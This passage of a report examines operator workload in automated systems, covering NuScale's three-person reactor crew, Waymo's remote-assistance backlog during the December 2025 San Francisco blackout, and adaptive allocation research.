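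The more important difference is that NuScale's operators can let the modules shut down and cool before they understand every alarm. At Milford Haven, the operators were trying to keep a unit running. A NuScale crew might also feel pressure to keep producing electricity, and would then give up some of the time the design allows.

### The simulator tests

NuScale tested the three-person crew in May 2019 in its own simulator in Corvallis, Oregon. Two crews each completed three scenarios. Three of the six participants worked for NuScale, though the company said that none had helped develop the tests or had access to the scenarios. Some had operated commercial or naval reactors, and others had never operated a nuclear plant. All had taken part in an earlier NuScale test, after 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours in the simulator. They practiced in the simulator for another 30 hours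 before this one.

NuScale built the scenarios around three kinds of demanding situations: an accident that required operators to add water, events affecting several modules, and failures of automation or controls. A computer picked the initial events at random from a list of high-workload tasks, and the designers turned them into realistic sequences.

The first scenario led to core damage whatever the crew did. The second combined a serious event on one module with further problems on another. In the third, one event affected every module, and the crew had to shut down all the affected modules by hand. The shutdowns involved many steps but had no deadline. If each took five minutes, two operators sharing twelve shutdowns would need half an hour. That delay would be alarming for aircraft in conflict but is acceptable for reactors that are already safe.

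To pass, crews had to complete the required tasks within set times. They had 15 minutes from the start of a fault to declare an emergency, a limit taken from existing plants. Both crews met all the criteria. The only unfinished task was an administrative one with no time limit, which they had put aside to deal with a fault.

NuScale also had the three-person crews rehearse with the 2016 scenarios, which allows a direct comparison with the six-person crews. In one scenario, the crew had to inject water into a module. The risk analysis allowed 56 minutes, and NuScale required crews to finish within three-quarters of that time.

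| Crew | Time to inject water |
|---|---|
| Six people, first crew | 12 minutes |
| Six people, second crew | 14 minutes |
| Three people, first crew | 10 minutes |
| Three people, second crew | 15 minutes |

Halving the crew made no obvious difference, as we would expect for a task that one person can do. The result is weaker evidence of how crew size affects work that the crew has to share.

### How hard the operators were working

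Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX during the formal test. NuScale used the unweighted version, with a scale from 0 to 100.

| Position | Average | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor operator | 21 | 15–28 |
| Second reactor operator | 13 | 10–15 |
| Supervisor | 18 | 11–25 |

These scores are surprisingly low for scenarios designed to be demanding. The second operator's average is about what people in other studies scored when they only had to wait. The crews may have had plenty of spare capacity, or quiet periods may have brought down the averages. Individuals also use the scale differently, and one participant in the 2016 test consistently gave higher ratings than everyone else.

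The highest rating was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario that ended in core damage. The NRC attributed it to the frustration scale, and both supervisors said the no-win situation was very stressful. The two reactor operators had fairly low workloads in the same scenario, so an average for the whole crew would have hidden the supervisor's stress.

When a crew's workload score was high, NuScale used interviews and observers' notes to look for the cause. A crew could not fail because of its score. This is a sensible way to use a questionnaire that has no agreed limit, but it means that the finding of "acceptable" workload was a judgement.

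To measure situation awareness, NuScale asked participants what the plant was doing, how important readings were changing, and what the crew's priorities were. Scores ranged from 90% to 100% and averaged 97%. In the rehearsal, the average was 93%, the same as for the six-person crews in 2016. Scores this high may mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a small loss of awareness.

In video recordings of some runs, the NRC's staff saw that the supervisor was heavily occupied with phone calls while both reactor operators were busy with procedures, so nobody was free to keep an overview. The averages did not show this. A smaller crew has fewer people to share such coordination work. NuScale responded by making the separate communicator one of the plan's staffing assumptions. A plant that changes any of these assumptions must first assess the effect on the crew's workload.

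The staff also asked why every scenario started with all three operators in the control room when the plan allows one to be elsewhere. NuScale replied that calling the third operator back would mainly have tested communications, and that the other two could start stabilising the plant. It added that in a busy event, assessing the emergency could wait until the third operator returned. The staff accepted this because no urgent action was needed to keep the reactors safe. But the 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency leaves much less room for delay, and a test starting with two operators would have been easy to run.

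### How far the tests support the plan

Six successful runs are weak evidence that a crew will almost always succeed. If crews of three failed one scenario in ten, and the runs were independent, they would still have a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row. Counting the six rehearsal runs would lower that to 28%. The same two crews did all twelve runs, so even the 28% figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

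NuScale also designed the plant, the simulator and the scenarios. The NRC checked this work by reviewing the methods, attending one of the two weeks of testing in 2016 and watching recordings of the 2019 runs. But no NuScale plant existed to compare with the simulator, so the simulator would probably not have shown any behavior of a real module that the designers had not foreseen.

The case for three operators therefore depends more on the plant's design than on the tests. If the reactors do stay safe for 72 hours without help, an overloaded crew can fall behind without causing an accident. The NRC approved the staffing plan only for plants whose safety analysis relies on no operator action in design-basis accidents, that need no more than two simple actions in rarer ones, and that keep the main features of the displays and alarms.

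### Removing the shift technical advisor

The NRC created the post of shift technical advisor after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. From January 1980, every US nuclear plant had to have someone on duty with a degree in science or engineering, or equivalent training, who could assess an accident and advise the shift supervisor. The original guidance barred advisors from operating the controls or taking command. The NRC meant the post to last only until training and control rooms improved, but in 2021 every operating US power reactor still had one.

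NuScale had identified 32 tasks for the advisor. It removed ten, mostly duplicates, and split some of the others into smaller tasks, for a total of 27. Of these, 17 were oversight tasks that the supervisor was already responsible for, eight concerned emergency plans, and two were administrative. NuScale concluded that giving the oversight tasks to the supervisor alone would not significantly increase the supervisor's workload.

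That may be true, but the advisor was there partly so that two people would be responsible for the same task and each could notice what the other had missed. Removing this overlap leaves the supervisor with the same work and one fewer check on it.

The NRC staff gave several reasons for accepting the change. Software now monitors the safety functions that an advisor would have had to assess from separate instruments, and the displays direct operators to the right procedure. The procedures are based on symptoms, so operators can respond without first diagnosing the accident. The second senior operator can advise the supervisor, and there is time to call in engineers from outside the shift.

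The second senior operator only partly replaces a separate advisor, because that person also works as a reactor operator and sees the same displays as everyone else. An advisor with no other duties is more likely to question what the crew believes. However, the NRC has preferred since 1985 that plants give the advisor's role to one of the senior operators, so many crews had already lost some of that independence.

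The ACRS agreed that three operators were enough and that the post could be eliminated, but called this a major departure that could set a "strong precedent". It recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the crew while the first plant starts up and until operators have experience running several modules. It also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer displays, and wanted training to include confusing partial failures of the displays as well as their complete loss.

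Partial failures deserve this attention because the displays now do part of the advisor's job. Operators who see a blank screen know they need another source of information, but a plausible wrong value gives them no such warning, as with the valve at Milford Haven that appeared to be open. NuScale's operators can cross-check the safety functions on a separate display system with its own sensors, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

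### Six larger modules and the same three operators

NuScale has since developed a design with up to six modules, each more powerful than those in the earlier design, which the NRC approved in May 2025. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its evaluation of the new design, accepts the same minimum crew of three, or an average of two reactors per operator instead of four. The NRC's staff reasoned that if three people could manage twelve modules, they could manage six. The new design also has no operator actions that the risk analysis classifies as important.

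That argument works for overload, but fewer reactors could make underload worse. The NRC recognised that operators with too little to do might turn to administrative tasks and be slow to notice a change in the plant. It judged the risk acceptable because one operator's main job is to monitor the plant, alarms signal changes, and any response can wait.

Alarms and the time available to respond are better safeguards than monitoring by operators. Bainbridge said people are bad at watching a system where very little happens. NuScale's staffing tests didn't measure this, because they used demanding scenarios and participants who knew something was about to go wrong. A test of underload would need to start with several uneventful hours, preferably at night.

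The control room for the six-module design was also unfinished when the NRC evaluated it. Before loading fuel, a plant's owner must show that crews can pass a full set of simulator tests with the final displays and controls. If those tests show that three operators are too few, the owner can change the staffing.

The NRC accepted the plan but did not change its general staffing rules. At the time of the evaluation, a company that wanted to run the six-module plant with three operators still had to request an exemption, using NuScale's tests as evidence. The NRC's rule certifying the twelve-module design specifies the original crew of six, so an owner would need an exemption from that rule to use three. No NuScale plant has operated yet, so the workload of a real crew on an ordinary night shift is unknown.

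## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests at once

NuScale's reactors can safely wait for an operator, but a driverless taxi that stops to wait may block a street. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests for help than the company's remote staff could answer promptly.

### How a car gets advice

A Waymo car's automated driving system steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel, and it can send a question to a remote assistance agent when a situation is unclear. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean, while others are requests for a path around an obstacle. Software sends each question to a free agent who is certified to answer that type. The agent replies,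 on average within seconds, and returns to a shared pool to wait for a question from any car.

Agents therefore don't watch over particular vehicles, as drone operators do, or take over the driving. The car decides whether to use their advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can wait or reject the suggestion. Waymo does have a tool that lets a specialist team move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training.

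While a request is pending, the car keeps trying to resolve it, and McNamara says it succeeds in the vast majority of cases before an agent replies. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, Waymo (2026) said the cars wait until an agent has handled such a request.

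Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That figure dates from 17 February, two months after the blackout, so it doesn't show how many were working that evening. It also includes the specialists who deal with collisions and the emergency services. Since agents answer only the types of question they are certified for, fewer than 70 may have been available for any one type.

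On an ordinary day, this arrangement removes a lot of work. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and Waymo's cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week. Each ride therefore used at most about a minute and three-quarters of an agent's time on average, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole journey. This estimate leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews who keep the cars running.

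### What happened on 20 December

The outage began with a fire at an electricity substation and cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's filing gives the company's side. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The following timeline combines the two accounts.

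| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars meet some dark traffic lights, without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down |
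| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week. The fleet also logged 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

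Some accounts count stoppages as cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, says over 1,500 stalled. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. The correct figures give an average of about 1.9 stoppages per car, though some cars may have had many and others none.

Waymo points out that dark traffic lights did not cause every stoppage, since cars also got stuck in congestion or behind other stationary vehicles. Its count of 7,000 crossings also needs caution, because a car that waited five minutes at a junction before driving across would presumably count as a success. The 1,593 stoppages add up to at least 53 hours, but the filing doesn't include their exact durations, the number of requests the cars sent or the time the replies took.

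In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, about 64, someone retrieved the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 of them and first responders moved two. But SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and thinks its records missed others because crews were too busy to write reports.

The city's dispatchers also spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busier than usual, with 3,978 emergency calls that day compared with an average of 2,785. Stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

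SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday, but acknowledged that it could not fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage. The surge in requests doesn't explain every incident, because firefighters moved the car at the substation more than two and a half hours before Waymo says the surge began.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

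An invented example shows how a company could have plenty of agents on most days and far too few during a blackout. Suppose 3,000 cars each need an answer once every 75 minutes on average, at unrelated times, for a total of 40 requests a minute. If each of 70 agents can clear one request a minute, they are busy 57% of the time. More than 70 requests would arrive in the same minute by chance only about three times a year, and the agents would catch up almost immediately.

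Now the power fails in one city, and 600 of the cars each start sending an extra request every ten minutes because traffic signals are dark. This raises the total from 40 to 100 requests a minute. The agents can clear only 70, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 13 minutes (900 / 70). Even if the rate of new requests then immediately returns to 40 a minute, the agents will need another half-hour to clear the queue.

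The company still has one agent for every 43 cars. As with the drones that all needed help at once, a ratio that works for unrelated requests fails when one cause triggers hundreds together. The basic queue formula from the drone example doesn't apply here because it requires requests to arrive more slowly than people can clear them. When they arrive faster, the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

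A real queue would level off sooner, because a car waiting for an answer at a junction won't reach another dark signal. About 540 of the 900 requests in the example would concern dark signals, so most of the 600 cars in the blackout would already be stopped. The other 360 would be routine requests, mostly from cities with working traffic lights. A shared pool of agents is efficient on normal days because any free agent can help any car, but it can spread one city's delays to the others. Waymo hasn't reported whether this happened in December.

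The agents go from being busy 57% of the time to 100%, which is tiring because they lose their pauses, but each still answers one question at a time. At the Milford Haven refinery, all the alarms went directly to two operators. Here the excess requests wait in a queue, and the delay affects passengers, other drivers and ambulance crews, so a survey of the agents' mental workload could miss most of the problem.

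The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Before Waymo had explained the delays, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. He noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fifth one first doesn't help, because it can't move until the four in front have gone.

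### Four remedies and what they cost

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it introduced as a precaution when its service was small. It can now mark a region as having a blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's director of product management told city supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. In the example, this would remove all 60 extra requests a minute, so the queue would not form. Waymo has also added an alert for staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

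Letting cars proceed without asking removes one check before they enter a junction. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, so a car that proceeds without asking must understand an officer's gestures. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A mistake in a message to the whole fleet can also affect every car in the region, and such a message only helps with problems that the company has foreseen.

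Triage means answering the most urgent requests first, such as those from a car blocking an ambulance or one at the front of a jam. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created such a system. Triage doesn't increase the number of requests that agents can clear, so other cars wait longer. A person or software also has to recognise the urgent cases, and a car may not detect that an ambulance three vehicles back needs to get through.

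Reserve staff would increase capacity, but keeping them always on duty would be expensive. The company in the example would need 143 agents, about twice as many as it has, to handle 100 requests a minute with each agent busy 70% of the time. On normal days the agents would be busy only 28% of the time and could suffer from underload. Calling in reserves when a surge begins would be cheaper, but if the reserves took 15 minutes to log on, the queue would grow by 450 requests. Waymo told the supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

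The company can also take cars off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox, a competitor, monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Individual cars could also stop waiting when a reply is late. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A taxi in a crowded city centre, however, may have nowhere to pull over.

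Withdrawing cars early leaves people without rides, possibly when they most need them, and some of the warnings will be false alarms. Withdrawing them also takes time, because the cars have to drive back through the same streets. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and complaints to the city peaked after the suspension.

A flood on 18 November 2026 tested this remedy. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. The early withdrawal may have prevented a much larger jam, but the reports don't allow a comparison.

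### What Waymo and its critics disagree about

Waymo argued in its January filing that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals successfully, that it had already identified improvements, and that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. Its tone had changed by March, when one of its managers said of communication with first responders, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

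A high success rate is only partly reassuring because it doesn't show whether the failures are clustered. Agents can deal quickly with failures at 2% of crossings if they are scattered, but if the same number happen within an hour in one district, the cars block one another and ambulances. San Francisco therefore wants companies to write emergency plans, rehearse them with the city and update them as their fleets grow. The city stressed that a much larger fleet, or a worse emergency such as an earthquake, could cause far more trouble than this blackout did.

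Smith questions whether the cars were coping without a human. A level 4 car must reach a safe state without help, and he argues that level 3 may better describe a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also says that first responders are in effect subsidising the companies by dealing with their stopped cars.

Critics also doubt whether remote advice is reliable. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a case investigated by the federal National Transportation Safety Board. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry had said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

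The car can refuse advice, which protects against some errors more than others. Its sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, for example. But if the car asks a question because it can't interpret a scene, it may have no good way to check the answer. A company that hurries its agents to clear a backlog may reduce the number of blocked streets, but the agents could make more errors that the car can't catch.

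### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask, among other things, how often their vehicles received remote help. None of the seven would say, and Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential. Motional did disclose what its agents helped with. It said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by the time it replied.

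Markey's office thinks that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since its cars resolve most of them without an agent. That is a fair objection, but the company could instead publish how many requests left a car stopped and for how long. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether one agent for 43 cars leaves enough spare capacity. An annual average would not be enough, because the December problem lasted only a few hours.

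The inquiry paid more attention to where agents work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and they hold Philippine driving licences. A message typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second makes no practical difference to a car that has been waiting for several minutes, though knowledge of local road rules could affect the quality of advice. Waymo told the supervisors that the agents' location had played no part in the blackout problems.

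Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### New rules and another traffic jam

California acted sooner, on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that set standards for remote agents and require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second limit, which took effect on 1 July, forces companies to keep people free for the hotline even when cars are sending thousands of requests, but it doesn't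 limit how long a car may wait for a remote agent to answer.

Three days later, Waymo's cars jammed San Francisco's streets again during the Fourth of July fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, while others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Some had run out of charge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Advice from more agents would not have moved those cars. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy their cars at major events.

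The April rules also let the DMV restrict where a company operates without suspending its whole permit. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The DMV now also collects reports of "immobilizations", including how long each lasted and whether several of a company's cars stopped at the same time, which would help reveal the next surge. But California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a stop counts only if it happens in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes before getting an answer to its request doesn't count.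 Under this definition, Waymo would have had to report at most about 64 of its 1,593 stoppages on 20 December.

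## Adaptive allocation: software that takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded

When requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote agents, the company could have added people, withdrawn cars or had the cars send fewer requests. Another response to overload is adaptive allocation, in which software takes over some of an operator's tasks while the load is high and hands them back when it falls.

Designers who fix the division of work in advance must choose between giving the operator too much to do in the busiest minutes and too little in the quiet ones. Adaptive allocation is meant to avoid both, but it works only if the software can tell when the operator needs help.

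### The control loop

An adaptive system repeatedly estimates the operator's load, compares the estimate with a threshold, takes over a task if the load is too high, and returns the task once the load has fallen. It works much like a thermostat, except that it cannot measure load directly.

The last step, returning the task to the operator, needs its own threshold. Suppose a system rates load from 0 to 100 and takes over a task when the load reaches 70. If the load is 72 and the task accounts for 15 points of it, the takeover lowers the load to 57. If the system returned tasks whenever the load was below 70, it would return this one immediately, the load would rise to 72 again, and the cycle would repeat.

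A return threshold of 50 prevents this. The system keeps the task at 57 and returns it only when demand has fallen enough to bring the load to 50. The operator's load then rises to 65, which is still below 70. In general, the system avoids this rapid switching if

return threshold + load of the task < takeover threshold

A wider gap means fewer switches, but it also leaves the machine in charge for longer after the operator could have resumed the task.

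### Chu and Rouse's rule

An early and unusually precise version of this idea appears in Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*. Their computer is a backup for a pilot who has to fly an aircraft and also deal with events in systems such as the engines and the fuel supply. It estimates the pilot's load by counting the events that are waiting. With six systems, the count is

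N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c₆n₆

where each n is the number of events waiting in one system and each c is the cost of leaving them there, so urgent events count for more. The computer starts helping when N reaches an upper threshold, M, and stops when N falls to a lower one, m. They set m to zero, so the computer kept working until nothing was waiting.

To choose M, they simulated 10,000 events with equal costs and looked for the value that would keep the pilot busy about 70% of the time. An earlier conference paper by Chu and Rouse, *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, gives the results.

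| | Events arrive slowly | Events arrive twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot flying | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot flying manually | 3 | 1 |

If each of the six systems can have only one event waiting, a threshold of 7 means the computer never helps. At the faster rate, it helps when three events are waiting if the autopilot is flying, but as soon as one is waiting if the pilot is flying manually.

The threshold number of waiting events has to depend on the pilot's other work, because the count leaves out the time spent flying. If each event takes six seconds of attention, a pilot with the autopilot on can clear three in 18 seconds. If flying takes up half of the pilot's time, the same three events take 36 seconds, and more will probably arrive in the meantime.

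Chu and Rouse tested the computer's help with eight engineering students in a simple flight simulator. The table shows the average time from the start of an event until it was dealt with, when the autopilot never failed or the student flew manually throughout.

| Who was flying | Events | No help | Computer helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Slow | 9.7 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| Autopilot | Fast | 15.8 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
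| Student | Slow | 23.6 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| Student | Fast | 27.8 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

The computer made no difference when the students had little to do, but it cut the delay by almost a third when they had the most to do.

In other runs, the autopilot could fail, and the student had to fly until it was working again. The threshold either stayed at 3 or dropped to 1 whenever the student was flying. When events arrived fast, the average delay was 19.0 seconds without help, 15.5 with the fixed threshold and 13.3 with the changing one. The standard deviations were 21.2, 11.6 and 8.3 seconds, so there were probably fewer very long delays, which matter most in an emergency.

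The changing threshold did not significantly reduce the effort that students reported. Chu and Rouse thought this was because the threshold applied only briefly, when the students were too busy with the autopilot to notice the extra help. Unlike real software, the computer in the experiment never missed an event or made a mistake.

### What can trigger a takeover

Queue length works as a trigger only if the job consists of separate items that software can detect. An operator thinking hard about a single problem has a short queue but a high workload. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes three other kinds of trigger: critical events, the operator's performance, and signals from the brain or body.

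| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the queue | Directly reflects work that is waiting | Misses work that doesn't arrive as separate items |
| Events, such as an engine fire or heavy traffic | Simple and predictable | Assumes that an event overloads everyone equally |
| Performance, such as missed signals | Shows that the operator needs help | Help comes only after performance has fallen |
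| Brain or body signals | Continuous, and can be calibrated for each person | Noisy, and the operator has to wear sensors |

A performance-based trigger could act earlier if it judged decisions before their effects appeared. For example, an air traffic controller who solves one conflict by sending an aircraft towards another makes the next few minutes harder. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (Ijtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that judged the quality of such decisions and offered support before workload rose. Traffic was safer and more efficient than under manual control. However, when a lower threshold made the system intervene more often, participants became more frustrated and less willing to accept its help. *Evaluation of a decision based invocation strategy for adaptive support* reports a later experiment in which controllers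 also received advice when they had made too many "self-complicating" decisions.

The trigger also has to suit the kind of help. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared triggers based on performance with triggers based on heart rate, pairing each with software that took over all or part of a task. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but when heart rate triggered partial help, people made about 114% more errors than with the other combinations. A designer therefore can't assume that the best trigger and the best kind of help, chosen separately, will work well together.

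### Does the timing matter?

If people do better with adaptive help than with no help, they may be benefiting from the help regardless of when it comes. A fair test of the timing also needs a group that gets help all the time, or one that gets the same amount of help at random moments.

In 1997, Brian Hilburn and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in an air traffic control simulation. Controllers had a decision aid all the time, never, or only in heavy traffic. Measures such as pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, suggested that turning the aid on only in heavy traffic kept workload under better control than leaving it always on or always off. In heavy traffic, pupils were about the same size with the aid always on as with it always off, though they may have been close to their maximum size.

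The controllers with adaptive help had the same aid in heavy traffic as those who had it all the time, so any advantage must have come from working without it in quiet periods. Staying involved during those periods may have prepared them for the busy ones. But if the advantage was a smaller rise in workload from quiet to busy periods, part of it could come from the quiet periods being harder without the aid.

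In a drone simulation published in 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used a neural network to detect when an operator was overloaded from brain, heart and eye signals. The system then provided help. Operators did better with this help than with no help or help at random times. They improved more when the system set the threshold for providing help for each person than when it used a group average.

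Random help can be a weak comparison for adaptive help if the two also differ in how often they switch. An experiment with 36 people addressed this by pairing participants. In one group, each person's brain signals switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Each person in a second group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, regardless of their own state. A third group got a random sequence. The first group did better, which suggests that the timing itself helped.

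In a further experiment, people supervised several unmanned vehicles and had to notice changes on a map. Software that recognised targets was either always available or came on when someone had missed too many changes. Both arrangements helped people notice more changes with a lower workload than working manually. The improvements were larger with the adaptive software, even though it gave people less help.

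The experiment by Aricò and colleagues was more realistic, but it compared adaptive help only with no help. Twelve students finishing a three-year air traffic control course each worked through two 15-minute scenarios, which began with light traffic and ended with heavy. In one scenario, the system changed the radar display whenever scalp electrodes indicated a high workload. It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more noticeable.

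The help came on more often in heavy traffic, as intended (p = 0.04). The brain-based estimate of workload in heavy traffic was lower with adaptive help than without it (p = 0.04), and students handled their tasks faster (p = 0.045). These p-values are just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers made several comparisons. NASA-TLX ratings were also lower with adaptive help, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.068). Because the researchers compared standardised scores, the results don't show how many seconds the students saved.

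The system also made the students' own tasks easier by changing the display, rather than taking over any of them. Some of those changes might have helped just as much if left on all the time. A comparison group that had the simplified display throughout would have tested this.

Together, these experiments provide fairly good evidence that well-timed help can work better than either constant or random help in short simulations. They provide much weaker evidence about a whole shift, when the operator and the software would have hours to adapt to each other.

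### Late and mistaken readings

Aricò and colleagues averaged the brain signal over 30 seconds, a compromise they chose with controllers and human factors specialists. A shorter average would have reacted faster but switched the help on and off too often. If workload jumps suddenly, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to get halfway to the new level, slightly longer than the delay that extra automation caused in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues.

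The system also makes errors in classifying workload. Before the main scenarios, each student worked through three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic to train the software to distinguish them. On this practice data, it classified the signal correctly 75% of the time on average. At that accuracy, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections, because overload is usually rare.

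Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes out of every 100, and a detector is right 75% of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded. It will turn the help on for 7.5 of the 10 overloaded minutes and 22.5 of the other 90, so the operator gets 30 minutes of help and doesn't need three-quarters of it. If the help takes work away, the false alarms could push a comfortable operator towards underload.

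Afergan (2014) suggests two ways to limit the harm in a system for planning drone routes. The system acts only when it is highly confident about the operator's state, and it changes only parts of the display that the operator has no reason to monitor. Under the first rule, the system misses some cases of real overload. The second avoids surprising the operator but rules out much of the help an overloaded operator would want most.

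### Switching takes effort too

Every handover creates two small tasks, because one side has to pass on information and the other has to take it in. Miller, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Workload-Adaptive Human Interface to Aid Robust Decision Making in Human-System Interface*, advise designers to map how tasks depend on one another and to put handovers where only one link connects two groups of tasks. They also warn that each task that can move independently makes the system more complicated. Five such tasks can be divided between a person and a machine in 32 ways, and the operator may face any of them.

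A takeover therefore has to last long enough to save the operator more time than the handovers take. If a task takes up a quarter of the operator's time, and handing it over and taking it back each require 10 seconds of attention, the machine must keep it for at least 80 seconds before the operator gains anything. The first 10 seconds also come when the operator is overloaded and can least spare them, a fault shared by what Wiener called clumsy automation.

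In experiments with 120 people in a multitasking simulation, workload stayed higher for a while after a task moved between manual and automatic control. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews evidence that people are slower and less accurate just after switching tasks, and that in most of the studies this loss grew as they tired. A clear cue or time to prepare made switching easier, so an adaptive system could announce a handover a few seconds ahead, though that delays the help.

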